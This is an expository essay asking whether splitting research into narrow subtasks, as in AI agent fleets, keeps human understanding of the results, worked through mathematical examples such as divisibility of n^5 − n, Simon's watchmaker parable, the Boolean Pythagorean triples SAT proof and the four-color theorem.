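# Does breaking research into narrow subtasks preserve human understanding of the results?

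## What does it mean to understand why a result holds?

Decomposition means dividing a problem into subtasks, giving them to different workers, and combining the answers. Mathematicians split long proofs into smaller statements, and software engineers divide up programs in a similar way. AI companies use fleets of AI agents, in which many copies of a model work at once on parts or variants of one problem. Each worker may see very little of the whole, so even a well-run project can produce a result that nobody can explain, although there is good reason to accept it.

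The problem is easiest to study in mathematics, because mathematicians can establish whether a result is correct without establishing whether anyone understands it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, describes an extreme case. In November 2026 a computer-checked proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The person who released the proof says he does not fully understand it.

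### Knowing, verifying and understanding

Most people who know that there are infinitely many primes know it because a teacher or a book told them. Someone who works through Euclid's proof line by line and finds no error has verified for herself that the result is correct, but she could do that without grasping the reasons for it. Understanding why the result holds means grasping those reasons. A person can show this understanding by, for example, explaining the result, adapting the argument to a new case or predicting when it would fail.

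Mathematicians have long held that verifying a result, however carefully, is not enough to understand it. *Understanding in mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2024) starts from a 1908 passage in which Henri Poincaré remarked that most readers of a proof also want to know why its steps come in one order rather than another. Until they know that, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

A proof is an argument that a statement must be true given certain starting assumptions. A lemma is a smaller statement that the author proves along the way and then uses in the main argument. Ordinary proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof spells out every step in a logical language with fixed rules, so that a program can check it. People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, and Lean is the most used one in 2026. A user of Lean states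 a theorem, which appears as a goal, and then gives commands that replace the goal with simpler ones until none remain. Lean treats the statement as a type (roughly, a specification of what a program must produce) and the proof as a program of that type. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that when Lean accepts a proof, it has confirmed that the program has the type its author declared, and has not just tested it on examples.

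That is about as strong as verification gets, but as Collas points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), no machine certifies whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Knowing that a proof was accepted also doesn't tell anyone why the result holds. In *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow asks whether readers would be satisfied with a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of his field, if they couldn't understand it.

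Length and machinery are not the only obstacles, though. A three-line proof can leave the reason out. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs of an old fact: if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product 65 is 8² + 1². One proof consists of an identity:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

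High school algebra is enough to check the identity, but it doesn't explain where the expressions came from. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm. Swapping i for −i throughout a calculation keeps the calculation valid, so the mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, and therefore the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since the sums of two squares are the norms, the product of two such sums is also a sum of two squares. Both proofs make the theorem equally certain, but a reader who knows the second can replace i with √−2 and see that numbers of the form a² + 2b² have the same property, while a reader who knows only the first has to look for another identity.

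### Thurston's answer to why anyone wants more than certainty

The best-known defense of understanding as the aim of mathematics is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, a topologist and Fields medalist, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and he measured success by whether people can think more clearly afterwards. He thought it a mistake to start by asking how mathematicians prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of theorems. He noted that beginners with a computer sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want the printout after all.

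Thurston argues that understanding takes many forms and varies from person to person, so we have to ask who understands what, and when. He lists seven ways of thinking about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, instantaneous speed and the best linear approximation near a point, and notes that the differences between them start to disappear once someone translates each one into a formal definition. When he presented his work on three-dimensional spaces, topologists could take in some parts of the proof in two minutes while analysts needed an hour's lecture even to begin, and for other parts the reverse was true.

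Thurston also gave a warning from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published the most important ones in what he calls a conventional, formidable style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, even though plenty of interesting questions remained. He blames his papers, which recorded his conclusions without the background needed to understand them, and also a system of credit in which other people saw little left to gain. We can't separate those two causes from his recollection alone, but he does describe correct, published theorems that few people could learn from.

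*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget it was a reply. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized him for a grand insight whose proof he never fully published. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they read him as wanting less emphasis on rigor, although he had expressly denied wanting any weaker standard of proof. They also answered that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. This warning is fair. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, review evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable, so a quotation from one famous mathematician cannot establish what the profession values. Some of the essay is also out of date. Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant"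 for the time being, but neither description holds now.

The case for understanding does not depend on his authority, however. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* argues that unless someone understands why the method used to prove the Riemann hypothesis works, nobody can apply the idea to the next problem. An AI system might apply it instead. That would get more theorems proved, but the people reading them would be no better able to explain why they hold.

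### Signs that somebody understands

Thurston says that understanding is internal and hard to be fully aware of, even for the person who has it. Asking people whether they understand is therefore a poor test. Avigad proposes looking at abilities instead. A teacher who is asked what she means by saying that a student understands complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply correctly. Avigad had argued for this view in a 2008 chapter, "Understanding Proofs". Hamami and Morris quote part of its list of abilities, which includes giving a high-level outline of a proof, distinguishing the key or novel points from the straightforward ones, and explaining why certain steps were to be expected.

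Hamami and Morris ask how a reader reaches that state. They regard a written proof as the record of someone carrying out a tree-shaped plan. The root is the intention to prove the theorem, which the proof's author divides into smaller intentions, and those into still smaller ones, down to single inferences. To understand the proof, a reader has to reconstruct this tree and reach each branching decision by her own reasoning. Few readers do all of this, but understanding comes in degrees, and the tree is useful for locating what a reader has missed.

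Their test case is a proof of a few lines that James McKay published in 1959. It concerns finite groups, which are finite sets with an associative multiplication, an identity element 1 and an inverse for every element. The theorem states that if a prime p divides the number n of elements, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay considers the nᵖ⁻¹ lists of p elements whose product is 1, and puts two lists in the same family if one is a rotation of the other. Each solution x gives a list that repeats x p times, which forms a family by itself. Every other family has p members. If there are r solutions and s larger families, counting the lists gives r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it divides r.

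A student can check every step of that and still wonder who would think of counting such lists. Hamami and Morris find an answer in McKay's own introduction, which looks at the case p = 2. In the multiplication table of a group with an even number of elements, each row contains the identity exactly once, so the identity appears an even number of times. Away from the diagonal, the identities come in pairs, because ab = 1 implies ba = 1. That leaves an even number on the diagonal, and these correspond to the solutions of x² = 1. McKay's lists and rotations extend this argument from two factors to p. The table supplies the reasoning behind the branch of the tree where the student was stuck, though it doesn't make the proof any more certain.

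Philosophers have set similar tests for understanding outside mathematics. Alison Hills holds in "Understanding Why" (2016) that understanding why p is true takes more than correctly believing "p because q". On her account, a person must also be able to explain how q and p are related, conclude p on learning q, and do the same in similar cases.

Some of these tests are easier to fake than others. People can memorize and recite an explanation or a list of key steps, but it is much harder to fake an answer to a question they have never seen. So the most informative test is usually to ask what would happen if one of the assumptions were different.

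### Four workers and the number 30

For any whole number n, n⁵ − n is divisible by 30. It equals 30 for n = 2, 240 for n = 3, and 1,020 for n = 4. A manager who wants a proof could divide the work among four workers. The first three would show that n⁵ − n is divisible by 2, 3 and 5 respectively, and the fourth would combine their results.

The worker on 5 notes that if n leaves remainder r on division by 5, then n⁵ − n leaves the same remainder as r⁵ − r, so she has only five cases to check. The remainders 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 0, 0, 30, 240 and 1,020, all multiples of 5. Her colleague on 3 checks the remainders 0, 1 and 2 and gets 0, 0 and 30. The one on 2 checks 0 and 1 and gets 0 both times. The fourth worker observes that no two of the numbers 2, 3 and 5 share a factor, so anything divisible by all three is divisible by their product. This step can fail when the numbers do share a factor,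 since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. That completes the proof, and all four now know that the result is true. A proof assistant could settle it by brute force, checking each of the thirty remainders that n can leave on division by 30.

The four of them could not use their reports to predict which numbers divide n⁷ − n for every integer n. They could start again and test one prime after another, but that would be a new investigation.

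Fermat's little theorem helps explain why 30 divides n⁵ − n for every integer n. By this theorem, if p is a prime and n is not a multiple of p, then nᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Write n⁵ − n as n(n⁴ − 1), and suppose p is a prime for which p − 1 divides 4. If p divides n, it divides the product. If not, n⁴ is a power of nᵖ⁻¹, so it also leaves remainder 1, and p divides n⁴ − 1. The divisors of 4 are 1, 2 and 4, so p can be 2, 3 or 5. All three primes therefore divide n⁵ − n, and so does their product, 30.

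For n⁷ − n, the condition is that p − 1 divides 6. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and adding 1 to each gives 2, 3, 4 and 7. Of these, 2, 3 and 7 are prime, and their product is 42. The same method works for any exponent k.

| Exponent k | Primes p for which p − 1 divides k − 1 | Largest number that divides nᵏ − n for every n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2, 3, 7 | 42 |
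| 9 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 |
| 13 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 13 | 2,730 |
| 15 | 2, 3 | 6 |

(No larger number works. For any other prime p, some n has powers that leave every nonzero remainder on division by p, and the divisibility fails for that n. The square of a prime p fails at n = p.) Someone who had only seen 30 change to 42 would be unlikely to guess that the exponent 13 gives 2,730 and the exponent 15 only 6.

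We can also explain why 30 divides n⁵ − n without Fermat's theorem, by writing it as (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2) + 5(n − 1)n(n + 1). Any five consecutive numbers include a multiple of 5, and any three include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number, so 30 divides both terms. This is a good explanation of the 30, but extending it to exponent 7 takes some work to find the corresponding identity, and it gives no hint of what happens at exponent 15. A person who has this explanation does understand something, but over a narrower range of cases than Fermat's theorem covers.

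Each worker mostly understands her own part. The worker on 5 can explain why five cases suffice, and she could run the same check for 7. But she cannot say why 5 passes and 7 does not, except that every remainder came out right for 5 and some came out wrong for 7. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, discuss this kind of answer using Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. Someone asked why could truthfully answer that its neighbors never fall either, but the useful answer is that 641 is prime.

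A separate question is whether anyone has an overview of how the parts fit together and why they suffice. The fourth worker does, provided she knew why it mattered that 2, 3 and 5 share no factors. If a script had multiplied the three numbers, nobody would. But her overview is only of this particular proof. She can reconstruct its whole plan, since the target was 30 and 30 is 2 × 3 × 5, so she understands the proof by Hamami and Morris's standard. They describe understanding a proof as most often a precondition of understanding why the theorem is true, and a vehicle for it. Here, understanding the proof is not enough to understand why the theorem is true, because the proof does not include the reason those three primes belong together.

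The missing overview is easy to get here because the ten calculations fit on a postcard. The proof is surveyable, meaning that a human mathematician can check it in full, whereas a proof with many thousands of cases may not be. Finding the reason behind the three primes takes more than reading. Someone has to compare the reports, notice that 2, 3 and 5 have something in common, and bring in a theorem that none of the reports mentions. The division of labor did not make this impossible, but each of the three checkers looked at only one prime and so could not see the pattern.

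It need not matter that none of the workers knew why the result holds. Hamami and Morris mention number theory proofs by Euler and Gauss that anticipated the methods of group theory. Later mathematicians could work out rational plans for these proofs that Euler and Gauss could not have conceived. Hamami and Morris think a reader can treat a proof by an AI system the same way, looking for a plan as if a rational planner had produced the proof.

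## Which ways of dividing an argument keep its reasons visible?

The manager who wanted a proof that 30 divides n⁵ − n could have divided the work differently. One worker could have proved Fermat's little theorem, a second could have derived the condition on p − 1 from it, a third could have listed the primes that meet the condition for the exponent 5, and a fourth could have combined those primes as before. Each worker would still have seen only one step, but anyone who read all four reports would have learned why the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and could have applied the same reasoning to n⁷ − n.

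So the problem in that example came from where the manager divided the argument. There is even a good case that nobody can understand a long argument until someone has divided it.

### Why division can help

Avigad (2017), in *Modularity in mathematics*, makes that case with an idea from software engineering. Programmers call a system modular when its components depend on one another in only a few ways and those dependencies run through interfaces. An interface specifies what a component does but not how. The interface to a mathematical proof is the statement of the theorem. Anyone who knows the statement, and knows that someone has proved it, can use the theorem without reading the proof.

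Suppose, for example, that x and y leave the same remainder on division by m. Then so do x³ + 3x + 7 and y³ + 3y + 7. In a brute-force proof, we write x as y + mz, multiply out the cube and collect the terms that contain m. This works, but the calculation would be very long with x³⁰ in place of x³. In a modular proof, we first show that adding or multiplying numbers with matching remainders gives results with matching remainders. The claim then follows for this polynomial and every other one with whole-number coefficients. (The worker on 5 relied on this when she replaced n by its remainder.) The modular proof is no shorter if we count the preliminary statements, but it shows that the claim holds because polynomials are built from sums and products. A reader who has noticed this will suspect that the claim fails for 2ˣ. It does, since 1 and 4 leave the same remainder on division by 3, but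 2¹ and 2⁴ do not.

Avigad also looks at Fermat's little theorem itself. Euler's 1761 proof fills well over a hundred lines in a modern sourcebook and consists of calculations with powers and remainders throughout. The modern version can be illustrated with p = 7. When divided by 7, the powers of 2 leave remainders 1, 2 and 4, then repeat. Multiplying those three remainders by 3, which is not among them, gives remainders 3, 6 and 5. The two lists have the same length, don't overlap, and together contain all six nonzero remainders. For any prime p, lists formed this way contain each of the p − 1 nonzero remainders exactly once, so the length of the first list divides p − 1. The powers of a number therefore complete a whole number of cycles by the power p − 1, which leaves remainder 1. Because the argument uses only general properties of multiplication and division, it also works in any finite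 group, where mathematicians know it as Lagrange's theorem.

Avigad thinks the rewritten proofs are easier to understand and easier to reuse for the same reason. A clear interface filters out information that the argument doesn't need, so the reader has less to keep in mind and the argument depends on fewer details of the original problem. He gives examples but no measurements, and admits that a precise model of the benefit would be "no small task".

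The filtering can also remove useful details. When a calculus textbook states that a function approaches a limit, it usually leaves out how fast, which someone needs to know to estimate the limit numerically. Interfaces make an overview possible, because nobody could keep every detail in mind. But they also let people use a theorem without reading or understanding its proof, so a large body of work can rest on parts that hardly anyone has examined.

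### Simon's watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity*, by the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), is the classic work on such systems. It tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only the piece he is working on when interrupted.

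Simon supposes that there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. For each watch, Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes only one. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, 20 times as much as Hora, who loses about 5. Tempus adds 1,000 parts without interruption in only about 4 attempts out of 100,000, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004, while Hora adds ten parts without interruption in about nine attempts out of ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per assembly. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives Simon's estimate that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

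Teaching notes from MIT say this calculation is off by a factor of two and credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error. The error seems to come from using 5, the number of steps Hora loses when an attempt is interrupted. Most of his attempts succeed, and a successful one takes ten steps. Adding n parts in a row takes an average of (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 steps. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps and Hora about 1,170 for his 111 assemblies, which makes Tempus about 2,000 times slower. Simon himself warned against taking his own figure seriously.

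The parable is about building things, though, so we can learn little from it about understanding them. Hora gains because a finished subassembly stays together when he is interrupted. Random groups of parts glued together would have helped him just as much, provided they fitted together afterwards, but an apprentice couldn't learn from them how a watch keeps time. People who check proofs gain in the same way from any division that lets them finish one piece and put it aside.

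Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems has more to do with understanding. In such systems, as Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarizes, interactions within a subsystem are stronger than those between subsystems, so in the short run each part behaves almost independently. Someone can then study one part at a time with only a rough account of the rest. Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thinks this is a little optimistic, because some connections cut across the hierarchy and are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict.

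A proof's correctness is fully decomposable, not just nearly so, because once someone has proved a lemma, nothing inside its proof can affect the theorem that uses it. Reasons are harder to separate, because parts that don't interact can still have a reason in common. The manager's original three checks were independent, yet 2, 3 and 5 all passed for the same reason.

### Lemmas and cases

Infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 3, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. One proof of this theorem uses the lemma that the product of two numbers of the form 4k + 1 also has that form. Suppose there were only finitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, and call them 3, p₂, …, pₙ. Let M be 4p₂⋯pₙ + 3. None of the listed primes divides M, and neither does 2, so all of M's prime factors have the form 4k + 1. By the lemma, M has that form too. But M leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, which is a contradiction.

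The lemma is a fact about multiplication that makes sense to someone who has never heard of the theorem. It also marks the place where the argument could break. For primes of the form 6k + 5 there is a matching lemma, because products of numbers of the form 6k + 1 have that form again, and the proof goes through with small changes. For 8k + 3 there isn't one. The product of 5 and 7 is 35, which is 8 × 4 + 3, so a number of that form need not have a prime factor of that form. (There are infinitely many such primes too, but this argument doesn't prove it.)

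In a division into cases, by contrast, each part is the original theorem with extra assumptions, such as one of the five possible remainders in the check for 5. The division can reflect an idea, as when a proof treats even and odd numbers separately because they behave differently. But when a great many cases differ only in detail, a reader learns nothing about one from reading another. The computer proof of the four-color theorem combined a long list of cases like these with more general arguments, while a later proof about Pythagorean triples consists almost entirely of such cases.

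### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that this is impossible. Such a coloring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

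A computer can check a coloring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Proving the other half requires ruling out every possible coloring. Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a list of true-or-false constraints, two for each triple: its numbers are not all red, and they are not all blue. Programs called SAT solvers can search for a way to satisfy such a list or prove that there is none. Heule and colleagues made the problem smaller before the search. They ignored any triple containing a number that occurs in no other triple, because that number can be colored last with whichever color works. They also fixed the color of 2,520, which occurs in the most triples, since swapping red and blue everywhere makes no difference. A reader can follow both steps and explain why they are allowed.

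Heule and colleagues then divided the search by a method called cube-and-conquer. One solver repeatedly splits the problem in two according to the color of one number, looking ahead each time to see which choice would simplify the problem most. Each branch ends in a "cube", a list of color choices for particular numbers. A second solver then shows that no valid coloring agrees with the list. They used a million cubes of between 12 and 49 choices each, and split each cube again to produce billions of sub-cubes. The computation took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or roughly two days on 800 processor cores. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes, which was too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

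Each cube has a short interface, a line or two stating that no valid coloring makes this number red, that one blue, and so on through at most 49 numbers. But these statements have no use outside this proof. Even combining them takes a computation, in which a solver confirms that the million cubes cover every coloring.

Someone who knows the method can explain how the constraints represent the problem (the program that writes them has 19 lines) and why a million failed cases together prove that no coloring exists. But her explanation would have been the same if coloring had become impossible at 5,000 or at 50,000. Heule and colleagues describe proofs from SAT solvers as, to a human, "a giant heap of random information".

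Heule and colleagues did find part of a reason. Once 2,520 is colored red, 2,304 of the numbers from 1 to 7,824 have the same color in every valid coloring. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are both red. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², the number 7,825 would have to be blue. But 625 and 7,800 are both blue, and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so it would also have to be red. The researchers write that this reveals why nobody can avoid the triples indefinitely. It does explain why 7,825 can't be either color, and anyone can check the sums by hand. But only the search explains why those four numbers have the colors they do, much as the domino in Hofstadter's example stays up because its neighbors do. The argument also doesn't help with three colors, for which they only conjecture that there is a breaking point.

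The theorem may have no underlying reason, in which case the division into cases isn't to blame for failing to show one. Heule and colleagues ask whether their theorem has a human-readable proof, or whether a gigantic list of cases is the best there is. They think it conceivable that every number of colors has a breaking point, but that the only proofs are like theirs and grow so fast that the general statement can't be proved from the standard axioms. Reading the cases won't settle whether there is a reason, because the checks for 2, 3 and 5 looked just as arbitrary even though there was a reason behind them.

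### What happened when people read proofs in levels

If lemmas convey ideas, displaying them clearly should help readers. In 1983 Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels. Level 1 gives the main ideas, Level 2 outlines how to carry them out, and lower levels fill in the details. Between levels, the writer can add a passage, which Leron called an elevator, to explain why the proof proceeds as it does.

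The computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommends a similar hierarchy in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), but his aim is to make it harder to prove things that aren't true. In a note on his earlier paper *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that he began with the usual sequence of lemmas, which "collapsed under the weight" of any nontrivial proof because he lost track of what he had already proved. His evidence is twenty years of his own experience, and it concerns verification more than understanding. In a note on the 2011 paper, he says the mathematicians who heard the talk behind it were open to his ideas but still not ready to try them.

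Leron wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove his claims, but some later authors treated them as established. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested the claims in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, first by interviewing six students who had read two proofs in levels. One was Leron's version of the proof about primes of the form 4k + 3, and the other used calculus to show that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except 0. Five of the six complained that the proofs jumped around, as did nine of the twelve students in a pilot study. One student said that by the time he reached the support for a claim he had forgotten the claim. Three of the six liked having a summary at the top, but two could not make sense of it. A pilot student objected that the elevator made the argument "sound like a story, not a proof".

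For a larger experiment, Fuller and colleagues recruited 300 mathematics students from 50 highly ranked American departments. Each student read one of the two proofs online, in a randomly chosen format, and then answered questions without looking back at it.

| Share of students who answered correctly | Calculus proof, ordinary (67 students) | Calculus proof, levels (135) | 4k + 3 proof, ordinary (33) | 4k + 3 proof, levels (65) |
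| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Transfer the idea to another problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Identify how the proof justifies or uses a claim | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Students who read the proofs in levels were better at choosing a summary of the calculus proof, but worse at recognizing how the 4k + 3 proof works on a particular list of primes. The first result is weak evidence, because its p-value was .043 and the study made nine such comparisons. The transfer question for the 4k + 3 proof asked which M would work for primes of the form 6k + 5, and most students got it wrong in either format.

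Choosing a summary comes close to testing whether a reader has an overview of the proof, while the other questions test whether the reader can use its reasons. The results suggest that levels may help a little with the overview, but there is no sign that they help readers use the reasons. Fuller and colleagues suspect that a summary helps mainly when readers already know the method, as most of these students did for the calculus proof. The students' own ratings would not have revealed these differences, since about half of those who read the 4k + 3 proof in each format said they understood it fully. However, the experiment was a hard test of Leron's format. The students had no practice with it, and many people who heard about the research thought his version of the 4k + 3 proof was needlessly complicated.

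A more recent study, *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026), had better results by letting readers interact with the steps of a proof. It linked the steps of written proofs to formal proofs in Lean, so a reader could pick a number, see each step worked out for that number, and trace which earlier steps it depended on. Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems this way and another pair with an ordinary written proof and a chatbot. On later questions about the proofs, they averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the linked version and 1.67 with the ordinary proof and chatbot. They were no better with the linked version at putting scrambled steps back in order.

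One of the theorems was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The two outer factors multiply to n² + 3n and the two inner ones to n² + 3n + 2. If p is the smaller product, the expression is p(p + 2) + 1, or (p + 1)². When the researchers asked students how to generalize this, a typical student who had used the linked proof wrote that one could change the spacing between the factors and adjust the added constant, while a typical student who had used the chatbot kept the + 1. The linked-proof student's answer is right. With a spacing of 2, for example, the constant becomes 16, and 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 is 121, or 11².

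That is good evidence that the students understood why the proofs work, but there were only a few students, and the proofs were short and algebraic. We also can't tell how much the links between steps helped, because Kambhamettu and colleagues tested them together with the worked examples, which students rated slightly more useful.

### When division preserves the overview

A reader can get an overview from the statements of the parts only if those statements mean something to her. She might test a statement by trying it on an example, or by thinking of another use for it, without reading its proof. The lemma about numbers of the form 4k + 1 passes this test easily, while a cube does not. Whether a statement passes also depends on the reader, as it did for the students who had to read Level 2 before Level 1 made sense.

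The number of parts at each level matters. Simon called this number the span and described a system with a very wide span as flat. His example was a diamond, a crystal of indefinitely many carbon atoms with no intermediate parts. A person can keep four lemmas in mind but not a million cubes. Nesting helps, as Lamport found, but sorting the cubes into ten boxes of 100,000 would help only if a person could state what the cubes in each box had in common. The same condition applies to the blueprints that split a proof into small statements for formalization.

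Someone also has to be able to explain why the parts suffice, and the boundaries have to follow the ideas. Avigad quotes David Parnas, who advised programmers in 1972 to list the difficult design decisions and build each module around one of them. Heule and colleagues instead divided their problem so that the second solver could finish most pieces in under two minutes, which was sensible for their purpose. Anyone dividing research among AI agents has a similar incentive, because each agent must be able to finish its piece. The checks for 2, 3 and 5 were easy pieces of this kind. Proving Fermat's little theorem is harder, and a manager who didn't already suspect that it mattered would have had no reason to assign it.

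## What did people lack after the computer proof of the four-color theorem?

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same color. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may have the same color. Francis Guthrie guessed this in 1852 while coloring the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

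The proof has two main parts whose statements make sense by themselves, but these parts break down into thousands of cases. Mathematicians could therefore explain how the two parts fit together, but not why the cases came out as they did.

### Kempe's plan and his mistake

The plan goes back to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a proof in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colors and considered one with the fewest countries, so that four colors are enough for any smaller map. He then had to show that this smallest counterexample can't exist. Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that it is enough to look at maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner.

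Suppose such a map has F countries (including the region outside), E borders and V corners. By Euler's formula, F + V = E + 2. Three borders end at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. If we multiply Euler's formula by 6 and replace 6V with 4E, we get 6F − 2E = 12. Each border is a side of two countries, so 2E is the total number of sides. So if we give each country with k sides a "charge" of 6 − k, the charges add up to 12. On a cube, for example, each of the six squares has a charge of 2. Since the total is positive, every map has a country with fewer than six sides.

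Kempe tried to show that a smallest counterexample can't contain a country like that. He removed the country, colored the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back. If it has two or three neighbors, a color is free. Four neighbors might use all the colors, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. Kempe started from the red neighbor and collected every country he could reach through only red and blue countries, a group now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain leaves the coloring valid, and if the blue neighbor isn't in the chain, the swap frees red. If the blue neighbor is in it, the chain and the removed country form a closed loop with green on one side and yellow on the other. A chain of green and yellow countries can't cross the loop, so a swap that starts at the green neighbor frees green.

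For five neighbors, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each was valid by itself because a chain of other colors kept it from spreading too far. In 1890, Percy Heawood noticed that the first swap can change colors in the chain that made the second one safe. The second swap may then spread to a neighbor whose color should not change, leaving no color free. Heawood still used part of the argument to prove that five colors always suffice.

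### Larger configurations

Since nobody could deal with the pentagon by itself, later mathematicians looked at groups of countries, called configurations. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that could be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it, typically because we can extend any four-coloring of the rest of the map to the configuration, perhaps after some Kempe swaps. Finding an unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible is enough to prove the theorem.

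To prove that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians move the charges around, a method that Heinrich Heesch developed and Haken named discharging. Wilson illustrates it with a 1904 result that a map without countries of two, three or four sides must contain a pentagon next to another pentagon or a hexagon. Suppose a map contained neither pair. Then every neighbor of a pentagon would have at least seven sides. Let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbors, which leaves it with zero. Hexagons also have zero. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need at least six pentagons among its neighbors to become positive, but then two of those pentagons would be next to each other. Larger countries start lower and can't become positive either. So no country has a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

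To show that a configuration is reducible, someone has to check the colorings of the ring of countries around it. George Birkhoff found the first important example in 1913, a diamond of four pentagons inside a ring of six countries. The ring has 31 essentially different colorings. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 do so after Kempe swaps. A person can check 31 colorings, but a ring of 14 countries has 199,291.

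### What Appel and Haken gave to the computer

Appel and Haken spent most of their effort on finding an unavoidable set. They kept changing the rules for moving charge until they expected the resulting configurations to be reducible. The final version had 487 rules, and they examined about 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged countries by hand. The computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility. They first announced a set of 1,936 and cut it to 1,482 for publication by removing repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones. They estimated that a person would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

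Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check this proof in the 1990s and gave up after a week. They were most worried about the part done by hand. Thomas writes in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of that part. The four decided to make their own proof on the same plan, using a computer for both parts, and published it in 1997 with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The argument that the set is unavoidable fills about 13,000 lines. A person could read them, although each takes some thought, and Thomas admits that he and his coauthors didn't have the persistence to check them without a computer. The reducibility part was too long even to write out in that form.

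### Did the computer make the theorem an empirical discovery?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken had changed what counts as a proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Traditionally, a proof convinces mathematicians, they can survey it by checking every step themselves, and they could in principle write it out formally. Tymoczko accepted that Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and formalizable, but nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians relied on a computer program for those calculations and trusted the result because of what they knew about computers, much as physicists trust a measurement because of what they know about their instruments. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first mathematical theorem known *a posteriori* (through experience) instead of *a priori* (by reasoning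 alone). Mathematics would then be open to the kind of error typical of experiments.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if it is too hard for some reader, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. He seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was also asking how people know the theorem, and that depends on how they checked the proof.

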